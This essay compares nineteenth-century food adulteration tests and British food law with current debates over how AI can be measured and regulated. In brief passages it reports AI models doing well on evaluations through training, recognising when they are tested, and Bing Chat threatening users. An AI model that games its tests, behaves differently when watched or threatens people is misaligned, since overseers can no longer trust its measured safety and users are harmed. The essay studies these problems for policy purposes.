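# Food Adulteration Tests, Food Law and the Regulation of AI

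## What food adulteration was and what a chemical test had to show

Food adulteration is the practice of secretly changing a food so that buyers get less than they asked for, or get something harmful. The seller may add a cheap substance, remove a valuable one, or sell a different product under the name of the real one. In a history of American food and drug regulation, the economist Marc Law traces the practice to ancient times and gives watered wine, skimmed milk and chalk in bread as examples. In the nineteenth century, towns grew, people bought more of their food from strangers, and dishonest sellers got better materials from chemistry.

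Alum, a mineral salt, is the usual example of an added adulterant. Bakers used it to make light, white loaves from half-spoiled flour. The London chemist Fredrick Accum, in *A Treatise on Adulterations of Food, and Culinary Poisons* (1820), described a trade that supplied them. One of its products, called "stuff", was one part alum to three parts common salt, in crystals small enough to hide the difference between the two.

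Food could be adulterated by removing part of it, as happened with milk. *Sophistication detected* (Atkins, 1991) describes how London milkmaids around 1800 let the milk stand for about twelve hours, skimmed off the cream, watered what remained and sold it in the streets. A writer in 1807 put the gain at about 22 per cent, or fourpence a gallon. Skimming milk without telling the buyer remained legal in Britain until 1875.

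In 1817 a London workshop made imitation tea from sloe and hawthorn leaves, paying pickers twopence a pound to gather them from hedges. Its workers boiled the leaves, pressed them, and curled them by hand over hot metal sheets. For green tea they added a yellow dye and verdigris, a poisonous copper compound. According to Accum's account of the trials that followed, one grocer paid two shillings and threepence a pound for the finished product, more than thirteen times what the pickers got.

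### Why buyers could not protect themselves

Most people who drank that tea learned nothing from drinking it. Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Dulleck and colleagues, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of something a shopper can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of an "experience good", whose quality a buyer can judge only by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the "credence good", whose quality the buyer has to take on trust even afterwards. A single food can belong to both classes. As Law points out, a buyer can judge its flavour and texture by eating it but has to take its list of ingredients on trust.

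The distinction matters because customers can respond only to defects they notice. Someone who gets sour wine can go to another shop next time, and the threat of losing trade keeps the merchant fairly honest. But a customer who cannot tell sloe leaves from tea has no reason to switch shops. The honest grocer pays more for stock and cannot show customers why it is worth more, so cheaper adulterated goods may drive genuine ones off the market.

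Asking an honest shopkeeper did not help much either, because he could be deceived too. Accum knew of brandy merchants who bought a preparation called "flash", believing it was burnt sugar and isinglass, a clarifying agent made from fish. It contained pepper extract, which made weak spirit taste strong. Many customers also had no real choice of shop. Atkins found that the worst milk was sold in the small general stores of the slums, where people bought a farthing's worth at a time and often owed the owner money. The best protection Accum could offer coffee drinkers was to own a mill and grind the beans themselves.

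For most foods, then, someone with a laboratory had to judge on the buyer's behalf. In Britain, Accum did this in print in 1820, and the physician Arthur Hassall did it on a much larger scale in the 1850s. But convicting a seller was harder than naming one in a book or a medical journal.

### What a court needs from a test

A chemist can correctly tell a friend that a jar of honey is probably half syrup, but convicting the grocer who sold it requires more. The test needs a set procedure and a limit beyond which honey counts as adulterated. The chemist must know how much genuine honey varies and have some idea of how often the test wrongly identifies it as adulterated. An official must also have taken the sample properly, and someone must settle the matter if the grocer's own chemist disagrees.

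The set procedure, or assay, allows a second laboratory to repeat the work and get the same answer. Every assay has a detection limit, the smallest amount of a substance it can distinguish from none, and "not detected" means only "below that amount". The *Framework for interrogation of honey authenticity databases (IHAD)* (2025), commissioned by Defra, Britain's food ministry, warns that two laboratories can report different results for the same honey just because their detection limits differ. It cites a survey of acacia honeys that counted anything under 180 milligrams of the sugar mannose per kilogram as none. A honey with 150 milligrams per kilogram would have passed that survey, but a laboratory with a more sensitive instrument would have reported the mannose.

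Natural variation in food also complicates testing. Milk changes with the cow's breed, her feed, the time since she calved and the hour of milking. Not all of Britain's public analysts, the chemists whom local authorities appointed to test food, allowed for this when they began work under an Act of 1872, and some set standards that genuine milk could fail. Atkins reports that a parliamentary committee concluded two years later that the milk supply had improved, though not without "serious injury and injustice to the milksellers". Honey is even harder to test because its composition depends on the flowers and the country it comes from. Laboratories have to compare a suspect jar with a database of genuine honeys, which is very expensive to build. *Exploring new methods to protect honey authenticity in the UK* (2025), from Britain's Food Standards Agency, states that no single test can confirm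 that a honey is genuine. Where tests give only an indication, the official advice is to weigh several kinds of evidence, including the paperwork that traces the honey to its source.

Chemists need an agreed limit to decide from a measurement whether a food is adulterated. Without one, they can agree on what a sample contains and still disagree about the offence. An old report by an analyst, held in the Wellcome Library, describes a case in which three analysts each tested a third of the same milk sample. They agreed on the total solids, meaning everything in milk except water, and that the milk had been watered, but gave three different figures for how much water had been added. The analyst who wrote the report and the Government Laboratory had compared the milk with different standards for genuine milk. When they used the same standard, they no longer disagreed.

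An invented example shows why the limit is hard to set. Suppose that genuine apple juice contains between 10 and 14 grams of solids per 100 grams, depending on the orchard and the summer, and that an inspector's sample contains 11. Even if the measurement is correct, the sample could be pure juice from a poor orchard or juice that started at 14 grams and was then watered down.

If the law sets the limit at 10, no honest grower fails. But a grower whose juice starts at 14 can add 4 kilograms of water to every 10 kilograms of juice and still pass, and one whose juice starts at 12 can add 2. If a sample reads between 10 and 14, the chemist cannot prove guilt from it alone. Measurement error extends this range slightly below 10. If a reading can be off by 0.2, the prosecutor needs one below 9.8. British practice is similar. According to Defra's group, the analyst gives the accused the benefit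 of the measurement's uncertainty, at a confidence of about 95 per cent.

The legislator could raise the limit to 11 and catch more cheats, but some genuine juices might also fall below it. If 5 in every 100 did, the test would have a false positive rate of 5 per cent, which is the share of innocent cases that a test wrongly flags. Suppose 1,000 juices are on sale, 100 of them are watered, and the test catches half of those. It would flag 50 watered juices and 45 of the 900 genuine ones, so nearly half of the accused growers would have done nothing wrong.

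Honey chemists meet the same difficulty when they look for "markers", substances that occur in cheap syrup and ideally not in honey. Defra's group borrowed an approach from forensic science, which divides the probability of the finding if the honey is adulterated by its probability if the honey is genuine to give a likelihood ratio. For example, rice syrup contains a compound called AFGP, which two Chinese studies did not find in any of the 160 and 106 genuine honeys they tested. Because the next genuine honey might contain it, the group allows for a rate of 1 in 107, or about 0.9 per cent. If 95 per cent of adulterated honeys contain AFGP (a figure the group assumes for illustration), the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.009, or about 105. The group calls this "moderately strong" support for adulteration. The ratio is not the odds that the honey is adulterated, which also depend on how common adulteration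 was to begin with.

Mannose is nearly as good a marker if it is rare in genuine honey. Some rice syrups contain it, but so do a few genuine honeys, such as chestnut and linden. If 1 genuine honey in 100 contains it, the ratio is 95. But in the acacia survey 15 of 61 honeys contained mannose, all of them Chinese, and the defence might argue that the cause was not adulteration but something else, such as early harvesting. If 25 per cent of genuine honeys contain mannose, the ratio falls to about 4. Changing that one assumption leaves the prosecution with very little of a case, even though the jar, the instrument and the reading are the same.

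Under the Sale of Food and Drugs Act, 1875, an officer who bought food for testing had to tell the seller so immediately after the sale and offer to divide it into three sealed parts, one for the seller, one for the analyst and one for the officer to keep for later comparison. The analyst's certificate was then sufficient evidence unless the defendant required the analyst to appear in court. Officers in England still generally divide samples into three, under *The Food Safety (Sampling and Qualifications) (England) Regulations 2013*, and Defra's group notes that a British prosecutor cannot use an analysis unless this procedure was followed.

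When the two sides disagreed, the magistrates could send the food to a referee laboratory, which in 1875 was the tax authority's laboratory at Somerset House in London. The Government Chemist's 2015 list of the office's legal duties includes the same work under the Food Safety Act 1990. A referee cannot settle every case, because foods such as milk spoil. According to Hansard, Parliament heard in 1893 that Somerset House would not analyse a sample too decomposed to allow a reliable opinion about what it had originally contained.

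### Detecting and proving

Whether an expert can detect adulteration and whether an official can prove it are easily confused, but one may be possible when the other is not.

Courts punished coffee adulteration without a chemical test. Accum wrote that the adulteration of ground coffee with peas and beans was "beyond the reach of chemical analysis", but he had just listed many grocers whom the courts had fined for it. An Act of 1803 had made it an offence for a coffee dealer even to possess roasted peas or beans made to look like coffee, so the excise officers, who collected the duty on such goods, searched the premises. At William Malins's they seized 1,567 pounds of ground powder. Two of the workers testified that they had roasted and ground the peas and beans, and the jury imposed a penalty of £100. The Crown also relied on witnesses to prove that tea was false. Accum could tell a sloe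 leaf from a tea leaf by soaking it for a day and looking at its shape, but the case against a grocer called Palmer rested on the testimony of two men who had picked the leaves, one of whom had also carried the finished product to the shop. The Crown won a verdict of £840.

In a milk case from another report in the Wellcome Library, the local analyst found 6 per cent of added water. The magistrate asked Somerset House to check, and it found 8 per cent. The magistrate still dismissed the summons, believing that the defendant had sent the milk out just as the cow gave it. This decision may have been more reasonable than it looks, because analysts don't measure added water directly. They calculate it from what normal milk contains, and a cow that gives poor enough milk can produce the same figure.

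What an official has to prove also depends on the wording of the offence. Under the general food Acts before 1875, the official had to show that a food was injurious or "adulterated", and the City of London's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health* describes the "interminable arguments" between expert witnesses over what "adulterated" meant. The 1875 Act made it an offence to sell, to the buyer's prejudice, food "not of the nature, substance, and quality" that the buyer had demanded. This was easier to enforce in clear cases, but in doubtful ones the court had to decide what quality a person who asks for milk has demanded, and it still needed a limit to do that.

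Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) now face both questions. An AI model is a computer program made by training, an automatic process that adjusts the program's internal numbers, often billions of them, until it does well on its training tasks. Even its makers cannot tell everything it will do by examining those numbers. The nearest thing to an assay is an evaluation, a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do. A simple evaluation might give a model 500 requests for dangerous instructions and count how many it answers. A researcher who counts 40 has evidence of unsafe behaviour. An official who wants to fine the company also has to know whether another laboratory would get 40, how many a careful company's model would answer, and how many are too many. The official must also know how often harmless replies are scored as dangerous, whether the tested model was the one the public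 uses, and who decides which result to accept if the company's own test gives 12.

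## Four views on whether the test or the rule must come first

A legislature could wait for researchers to answer those questions about AI, or it could pass a law now and expect the answers to follow. Food legislators had the same choice, and people still disagree about which course works. The test-first view is that officials can enforce a rule only once they can measure what it forbids. The rule-first view is that laws create the demand, funding and institutions that produce tests. The interests view is that trade rivalry, politics and legal powers decide what officials enforce, and that tests matter less. The measurement-trap view is that a test stops measuring what it was meant to measure once people gain by passing it.

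### Measuring first

Peter Barton Hutt (2005), a former chief counsel of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), argued in *Food Law & Policy* from the history of food that the test must come first. He compared two laws. England's Assize of Bread and Ale of 1266 banned adding anything "not wholesome for Man's body", and Parliament kept that wording until it repealed the statute in 1844. The current American food statute bans adding any "poisonous or deleterious substance that may render it injurious to health". Hutt remarked that legislators had found no more precise wording in more than seven centuries. The science behind the words had improved, however, so he called the story of food regulation "the history of science, not the history of laws and regulations".

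Part of that science was chemical analysis. The Roman naturalist Pliny thought that people could detect adulteration by smell, colour, weight, taste and fire, but they missed most of the subtler frauds. In the seventeenth century Robert Boyle showed how to detect some of these frauds by specific gravity, the weight of a substance compared with that of an equal volume of water. In 1909 the chemist C. A. Browne complained that American officials were still little better at detecting adulteration than the Romans. Fifty years later, methods could detect two parts in a billion, and by 2005 less than one part in a quintillion.

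Toxicology mattered as much, because someone had to decide what "injurious" meant. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine containing the poison diethylene glycol. FDA scientists compared the deaths with feeding studies and found that the lethal dose varied about tenfold among people and tenfold among test animals. They multiplied the two figures and adopted a safety factor of 100. If the highest dose with no observed effect on animals is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram.

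The safety factor doesn't fit Hutt's argument well, though. The scientists worked it out because their agency had to respond to a disaster, and Hutt attributes it to "regulatory necessity". Legal wording has also mattered more than Hutt allows. Britain's new wording of 1875 made it easier to prove clear cases without any advance in chemistry. Nor does Hutt think that science determines when a law is passed. Hutt credits Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* with triggering the American Act of 1906, after 27 years of hearings and reports. Hutt's argument works much better as an account of enforcement.

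Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, makes a similar argument about AI in *Building technology to drive AI governance* (2026). He writes that "we can't regulate what we can't measure" and gives examples from other fields. Oil and gas operators leaked large amounts of methane until infrared imaging from space could trace a leak to a particular site, and the European Union then required satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels. American fuel-economy standards depended on the chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car be driven in place, so its mileage can be measured repeatedly under the same conditions. In food, routine genetic sequencing of bacteria let investigators trace an outbreak to its source and recall the right product.

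Steinhardt also considers cost important. Subsidised milk depots proved there was a market for pasteurised milk, commercial investment then made it cheap, and governments could make pasteurisation compulsory. For AI, evaluation is often the expensive part. METR, which tests AI models, often spends several person-months on one set of evaluations, partly because people have to attempt the same tasks for comparison. Steinhardt expects testing to become normal practice once it is cheap.

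These examples show that measurement helped, but Steinhardt picked cases in which a rule followed. Steinhardt also calls the record of carbon dioxide in the air a foundation of climate policy. Charles Keeling began that record in 1958, but governments did not agree on binding international limits for emissions until 1997, so a rule can evidently come long after the measurement.

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, wanted governments to do much of the measuring themselves. They proposed that officials test AI systems in the form ordinary customers could get, much as a food inspector buys milk over the counter. Their model was a 2018 project called Gender Shades, which found that commercial face-analysis systems worked less consistently for some genders and skin types than for others. IBM updated its system in response. In 2019 the US National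 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found large differences between demographic groups. Gender Shades had built on an earlier NIST dataset and method, so public money had paid for part of the test before there was a rule to enforce.

Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did not do this, companies would pay for measurements that suited them, and surprised politicians would turn to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". Part of this soon came true when European legislators made major last-minute changes to their AI Act after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Jack Clark, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, restated the position as "measurement unlocks policy" in his newsletter *Import AI 446* (2026), where he also recommended Steinhardt's essay.

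Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, takes a more pessimistic view, arguing that a "verification problem" makes rules on developing advanced AI fundamentally harder to enforce than those on earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. Steinhardt thinks engineers can build the missing tests, but if Koonin is right, some of them may not be ready in time to be useful.

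### Legislating first

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that waiting for evidence is a poor plan if the companies that hold it have reasons to withhold it. They are responding to politicians and researchers who want strong evidence of a risk before any far-reaching rule. One of them was California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Newsom wanted proof of the danger, whereas Steinhardt wants an instrument that can show whether a company has complied.

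Casper and colleagues give several reasons why the evidence may not appear on its own. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers advise companies not to put known dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure. Industries have also asked for more proof to gain time. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

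Casper and colleagues base their answer on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what a company may do, such as by banning a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how the company does it, such as by requiring it to print nutrition facts. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because those produce the missing information. They list 15 aims for such rules, including registering models, reporting serious incidents and protecting employees who expose violations.

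The consequences of a mistake also differ between a ban and a registration rule. Some proposed rules apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. That amount is a proxy for the model's danger, used because it is easy to measure. If the proxy is wrong, a ban keeps a harmless product off the market, while a registration rule only makes a company fill in unnecessary forms. A crude measure may therefore be good enough for a rule that only requires registration.

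Most of the 15 aims lead to records-based rules, which officials enforce by inspecting documents and processes rather than by testing the finished product. Casper and colleagues expect the documents to change behaviour, since a court could compare one company's precautions with another's. But a company can document a bad test as thoroughly as a good one. The paper itself cites a study which found that many safety benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to score models, mostly reflected a model's general capability. A file of such scores would satisfy an inspector but provide little evidence of safety.

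Gillian Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, starts with an earlier step, registration, because you "can't regulate what you can't see". States had to register land, people and companies before they could tax or sue them, and they now register cars and pesticides. Hadfield proposes that developers of the most advanced models tell the government, in confidence, how large a model is, what data went into it, what tests they ran and what they know about its risks. They would not have to pass a test or run any particular one. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, as an employer checks that a new worker may legally work. If officials discovered a serious danger, they could stop sales by suspending the registration.

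Hadfield agrees with the test-first writers that dependable tests are missing. Researchers can buy a car, take it apart and crash it. When a company runs an AI model on its own computers, outsiders can send the model questions and read the answers, but they cannot easily tell whether the company has altered it since. Hadfield concludes that the law should begin by getting information from the companies.

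Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets" for the tests themselves, an idea developed with Clark. A government would set an outcome, such as a maximum rate of false statements by a chatbot, and license private firms to work out how to measure and achieve it. AI companies would choose among those firms. This is the purest form of the rule-first view, since the law creates paying customers for a test that does not exist yet. But the government would need its own measurement to check whether a licensed firm's method achieves the outcome.

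Both sides could cite American steamboats. A federal Act of 1838 told inspectors to make sure that boilers were safe but did not define "safe", and boilers kept exploding. In 1852 Congress required a hydrostatic test, in which an inspector fills the boiler with water under pressure to see whether it holds. Those who think the test must come first would point to the 14 years in which the vague rule did too little. Those who put the rule first would reply that it created the inspectors, and that its failure showed Congress what to add. Neither argument explains the loss of the *Sultana*, an overloaded steamboat with a badly repaired boiler that blew up in 1865 and killed more than 1,700 people. The test existed by then, but corrupt and careless enforcement had let the boat sail.

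### Asking who gains

The interests view works best on cases like the *Sultana*. People who hold it doubt that officials are simply trying to catch offenders and lack only the means. In *The Triumph of Conservatism*, Gabriel Kolko (1963) studied American business regulation from 1900 to 1916 and concluded that it was "invariably controlled by leaders of the regulated industry", and that big businesses had usually started the campaigns for it. In his account, the strongest supporters of meat inspection were the large meatpackers whom the public thought it was restraining.

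A large company may want inspectors on its premises because it can gain from a law that raises its own costs, as long as its rivals' costs go up by more. Suppose a law obliges every jam maker to spend £10,000 a year on laboratory tests. A firm that sells ten million jars a year pays a tenth of a penny a jar. One that sells 20,000 pays 50 pence a jar and may have to close.

Law and Libecap (2004), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, describe the rest of the theory, in which politicians get votes and campaign money from the firms they favour, officials get wider powers and bigger budgets, and newspapers get readers. Their study of the 1906 food Act found some truth in both this theory and the kinder explanation that reformers wanted to protect consumers.

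Coppin and High (1999), in *The Politics of Purity*, apply the argument to Harvey Wiley, the chemist who campaigned for that Act. They argue that Wiley, whom many people regard as a champion of the public, was secretly allied with firms that stood to gain from the law and expected it to enlarge the government's Bureau of Chemistry. In her review (2000), Suzanne White Junod calls them free-market economists who think that government intervention often creates more problems than it solves. Kolko, though, was a historian of the left, so the suspicion that business gains from its own regulation is not confined to one political camp.

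These writers can all accept that tests have uses. A trade under threat may pay for a test that exposes its competitor, and a chemist whose laboratory grows with every new offence has a motive to look for offences. On this view, knowing that a test exists is little help in predicting whether anyone will use it, or against whom.

The same suspicion arises in AI policy. Casper and colleagues report that a well-known article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not list the company ties of five of its 17 authors. (It later added a general note that some authors had other affiliations.) People who ask for more measurement can also have interests, though having an interest does not make anyone wrong. Steinhardt's organisation builds evaluation tools, and Clark set up measurement teams at Anthropic.

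The interests view can easily explain anything. Its proponents can say that companies that support a law have captured it and that companies that oppose it are protecting their profits. To make the view worth testing, they have to name the likely winners in advance and predict that enforcement will follow those winners' interests even where the tests support a different decision.

### When passing becomes the aim

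In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue that a test may stop working because officials use it, even if those officials are honest. They start from an observation that the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975: people who know how they will be assessed work on the measure and neglect what it was meant to track. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on revenue pushes this quarter's sales at the expense of later profits.

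Their industrial example is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and cut emissions until it ended. American regulators learned of this in 2015, after researchers had measured the exhaust on ordinary roads and found that it was dirtier than in the test. Laboratories run such tests on chassis dynamometers, the same machines that Steinhardt credits with making fuel-economy standards possible. The rollers gave repeatable readings for both fuel economy and emissions, but their repeatability also made the emissions test predictable, and Volkswagen's engineers exploited that.

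Gasser and colleagues think the problem is worse in AI. Milk does not adjust to a test, so a dairyman who wants to beat one has to find out how it works, think of a way round it and take the risk of trying. An AI model can learn to do well on an evaluation during training, without anyone deciding to cheat. Accidents can also spoil a test. OpenAI disclosed that questions from several standard benchmarks had got into GPT-4's training data, which made it hard to tell how far its scores reflected ability rather than familiarity with the questions. There is also evidence that some models can recognise when someone is testing them.

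The essay proposes three principles for living with this. The first, "reflexive oversight", means that regulators plan from the start to revise their own measures. The FDA already asks makers of AI medical devices to say in advance how they will change a device after release and check the changes. The second, "metrics pluralism", means using several measures that trade off against each other without combining them into one score. For software that selects job applicants, these could be how well it picks suitable people, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether it works as well on new applicants as on old ones. The third principle is to learn from the decay of a measure. Regulators would keep checking whether test scores still matched what happened in real use, and every major evaluation would lapse after a set time unless someone showed that it still worked.

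The last idea would cause trouble in court, where a defendant could reasonably object if the procedure and the limit kept changing. The essay's closing example is the Hubble telescope, which went into orbit in 1990 with a misshapen mirror because the instrument used to check it was out of adjustment and nobody had made an effective independent check. This is a good argument for a second test, but it isn't evidence that tests become less reliable when people have a reason to beat them, because nobody was trying to beat the first one.

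Gasser and colleagues call this decay inevitable but give no rate. The rate is what matters to a legislator, because a test that catches offenders for 40 years before sellers learn to beat it is excellent.

### Where the views part

The food record can count for or against each view, because they predict different things.

The views imply different timing for laws and tests. A strong version of the test-first view, which goes further than Hutt would, implies that a law should follow soon after chemists publish a usable method, and that countries with the method should legislate before those without it. The rule-first view implies that most useful methods should appear after the laws they are needed to enforce. If interests decide when laws are passed, a good test may go unused for decades until a trade feels threatened or a scandal frightens voters.

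The views also differ over laws that had no adequate test behind them, and Britain's food Act of 1860 will be an early case to check. The test-first view predicts few prosecutions and many acquittals until an assay arrives. The rule-first view predicts that such a law may start badly but will lead to laboratories and agreed standards. It also predicts that officials will sometimes manage without chemistry, as the excise officers did when they searched for roasted peas. Holders of the interests view would look for offences that chemists could prove but that nobody with the power to prosecute acted on.

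Once a test is in use, it may determine the rule, because the legal limit has to be a figure that a laboratory can measure. The test-first view predicts that legal limits will tighten as instruments improve. The measurement-trap view predicts that sellers will make products that only just meet the limit, like the apple grower who waters rich juice down to the legal minimum. Convictions would then fall while the juice got worse. On the rule-first view, legislators should notice this and change the limit. On the interests view, the limit should be the one the stronger trade wants.

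The dispute over how long a test survives as a legal target is mostly between the test-first and measurement-trap views. On both views, sellers will look for ways around the test. On the test-first view, chemists will respond with better methods and at least keep up with them. On the measurement-trap view, each test will lose its value after it becomes official, and faster where beating it is more profitable. Comparing these predictions requires counting the years from a test's adoption to its first known evasion, and from that evasion to the test's replacement by officials.

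Whether any of this applies to AI is less certain. The best-known comparisons are with industries other than food. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) examines nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds that the right model depends on how AI develops. Rules like those for nuclear technology may suit AI if it is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, while looser arrangements like the Internet's may be enough if the risks turn out to be minimal.

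Food appears in the AI literature mainly as a contrast to AI or as a success story. Hadfield calls it a field with well-understood risks, which is true now but was not in 1820. Steinhardt's food examples concern bacteria, which sellers do not add on purpose. Adulteration is closer to the AI case in one important way, because the people whose product is tested know more about it than the tester does and profit if it passes.

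If the comparison holds, the test-first view predicts that regulators will enforce AI rules where an outsider can repeat the test and struggle to enforce them elsewhere. The rule-first view predicts that registration and reporting laws will lead to usable tests within some years of being passed. The interests view predicts that the largest companies will support the rules that cost their rivals most and weaken the other rules, however good or bad the tests are. The measurement-trap view predicts that models will improve faster on the evaluations named in the law than in ordinary use.

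## Britain from 1820 to 1875: a test without powers, then powers without agreed limits

Britain is a poor fit for the strong version of the test-first view. Accum published his treatise in 1820, but Parliament passed no general law against adulterated food until 1860. The law had so little effect that Parliament reworked it in 1872 and again in 1875.

### Tests for minerals but not for plants

Accum's tests worked much better on metals than on plant matter. He told readers to shake suspect green tea with ammonia, which turns blue if the leaves contain copper. Chemists owed their skill at detecting metals largely to mining. *The analytical chemist in nineteenth century English social history* (Campbell, 1971) describes how mineralogists examined ores with a blowpipe, a tube for blowing air through a flame, and how one of them could find tiny traces of copper in writing paper. By 1800 chemists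 could detect every known metal in a solid compound. Plant matter was harder to identify because coffee, peas and chicory consist mainly of the same few elements, such as carbon, hydrogen and oxygen. Breaking a sample down into its elements therefore told a chemist very little about which plant it came from.

Parliament could therefore have banned poisonous metal colourings in the 1820s, and chemists could have proved many of the offences. Atkins gives several reasons why it did not. Accum lost his reputation in 1821, when he was accused of stealing from a library, and left the country. Politicians believed in free trade and did not want to interfere with food. Shopkeepers were respectable and had political influence. The excise policed tea, coffee, tobacco, hops and sugar, but did so to protect the taxes on them. Bread was an exception. According to the City of London report, an Act of 1836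 set the first clear standard for it, a list of permitted ingredients.

Works on food adulteration continued to appear in the thirty years after Accum's treatise. Clayton (1908), in *Arthur Hill Hassall, Physician & Sanitary Reformer*, lists several, including an analysis of poisonous sweets that the medical journal *The Lancet* printed in 1831. None of them led to a general law.

### Chicory in the coffee

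The government had a law against selling chicory as coffee but said it lacked a test to detect it. Roasted and ground chicory root looks like ground coffee and was much cheaper. Hansard's *Supply Adulteration of Coffee* records that in 1850 the MP Edward Cardwell told the Commons that coffee at a shilling a pound was usually three parts chicory to one part coffee. An Act of 1822 let grocers sell chicory under its own name but penalised them for selling it as coffee. But only the excise could prosecute, and it took its orders from the Treasury.

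In 1832 the Treasury warned grocers that they would face the consequences if they went on mixing chicory with coffee. In 1840 it told the excise to drop its cases, although the excise board still wanted to enforce the law, according to Hansard's *Chicory and Coffee*. *Justice to Chicory*, an 1852 article on Dickens Journals Online, explains that Parliament had put a customs duty on chicory, and the Treasury took this to mean that Parliament had intended to allow the mixture. The Treasury added that the revenue lost nothing as long as duty was paid on the chicory, and that between seller and buyer "Government should interfere as little as possible".

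In May 1850 the MP Thomas Chisholm Anstey asked the government to start prosecuting again. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir Charles Wood, replied that he had asked the revenue commissioners for a reliable test. They had told him that "neither by chemical nor by any other mode" could anyone be certain whether a mixture contained chicory. To prove a case, the excise would have to persuade shop assistants to testify against their employers.

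This sounds like the test-first view, stated by the minister in charge. But Anstey had just pointed out that in 1847 Wood had prosecuted two sellers for putting chicory in tobacco, at 5 and 3 per cent. This suggests that revenue officials looked harder when the government had money at stake, though chicory may have been easier to find in tobacco than in coffee, so Wood may still have been right about coffee. He said openly that the government protected tobacco for the sake of the revenue and tea for the sake of health, and that coffee drinkers should follow the maxim *caveat emptor*, "let the buyer beware".

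Arthur Hassall, a London physician who had spent years studying algae and human tissue under the microscope, disproved the claim about tests in just over ten weeks. According to Clayton, Wood's statement prompted him. On 2 August 1850 Hassall read a paper on coffee to the Botanical Society of London. He had examined the powder's physical structure rather than its chemical composition. Coffee is a seed, with hard, thick-walled cells that hold drops of oil. Chicory is a root, with softer cells and long tubes that once carried water up the plant. Roasting and grinding break these structures up, but many of the pieces remain large enough to recognise.

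Robert Hooke had published microscope drawings of plant cells as early as 1665. Lenses had improved greatly since then, and several of Hassall's contemporaries had already used microscopes to identify starches. But no one had had a reason to examine shop coffee systematically until a dispute arose over whether to enforce an existing law. This gives some support to the rule-first view, though the law itself provided no funding.

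The test did not change Wood's policy. In June 1851 Thomas Baring, an MP with interests in the coffee trade, moved that the Treasury withdraw its 1840 order. Wood now conceded that "by a minute process" one could detect chicory in coffee, but said that adequate proof would still be very difficult to produce. Hansard's *Chicory Adulteration of Coffee* records his other arguments. He had received petitions against interference, including one from 1,076 London grocers, and he believed that nine buyers in ten knew what they were getting and liked it. A grocer in South Shields had written to say that he once ran out of chicory and sold pure coffee for a day, and that customers complained and returned it for about a week. Edward Stanley answered that those customers were probably objecting to the price. Two other MPs spoke for the chicory growers of Lincolnshire and Essex, and the motion failed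 by 94 votes to 89.

Policy changed the following year. In June 1852 the botanist John Lindley wrote to the Inland Revenue, which by then ran the excise, that there was "no difficulty" in detecting the mixture under a good microscope, however fine the powder. *International Coffee Day*, published by LGC, the company that grew out of the government's laboratory, prints part of his letter. It also describes a simpler test, in which roasted chicory dropped into cold water gives off a pale amber cloud and coffee does not. On 3 August the Treasury forbade grocers to sell coffee mixed with chicory, according to Dickens Journals Online. By March 1853 the Treasury had settled on a compromise, which the Chancellor explained to the Commons, according to Hansard. Grocers could sell the mixture if the packet was labelled as a mixture, and the revenue would prosecute anyone who sold it without a label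 or added anything else.

The test had existed for two years when the Treasury issued the order, eight weeks after Lindley's letter. It had taken away the government's best excuse, but it probably did not change the policy until people who already disliked that policy were in charge. Wood had left office in February 1852. Benjamin Disraeli was Chancellor when the order was issued, and William Gladstone when the Treasury allowed labelled mixtures. Both had voted for Baring's motion in 1851.

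The interests view explains the delay better than the other three, but it would have been hard to use to predict the outcome. Coffee planters and importers had money and friends in Parliament, but so did the chicory growers and the grocers, and in 1851 the difference was five votes. Predicting that the stronger trade would win requires some way to tell which trade is stronger.

The compromise also suited the microscope, which can show an analyst that coffee contains chicory but gives only a rough idea of how much. A rule that unlabelled coffee must be pure can be enforced by detecting chicory, without measuring it. The Chancellor's answer set no maximum for the chicory in a labelled packet, and a maximum would have been much harder to enforce.

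### The *Lancet* survey

Eleven days after Hassall read his paper, he and Thomas Wakley, the editor of *The Lancet*, agreed on a much larger project. Hassall would buy food, drink and drugs in and around London, analyse them, and write reports for the journal under the name of the Analytical Sanitary Commission. The reports would give the name and address of every seller whose goods proved adulterated. Wakley would pay the costs and take the legal risk. When the reports were published, they also named the sellers of genuine samples.

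The first report appeared on 4 January 1851 and the series ran for about four years. Hassall himself went to shops in rich and poor districts, accompanied by a witness. Clayton puts the total at nearly 2,500 analyses and credits Hassall with more than 2,300 of them. The chemist Henry Letheby helped with some of the chemical work. Most of the new findings came from the microscope, which in one case let Hassall detect one part of turmeric in 547 parts of mustard.

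Publishing sellers' names had some of the effect of a law. General complaints about grocers had not hurt any particular grocer, but one named in *The Lancet* had a reason to say where he had bought his stock. A writer in the *Quarterly Review* noticed that named retailers were glad to blame the manufacturer, which often brought out the truth.

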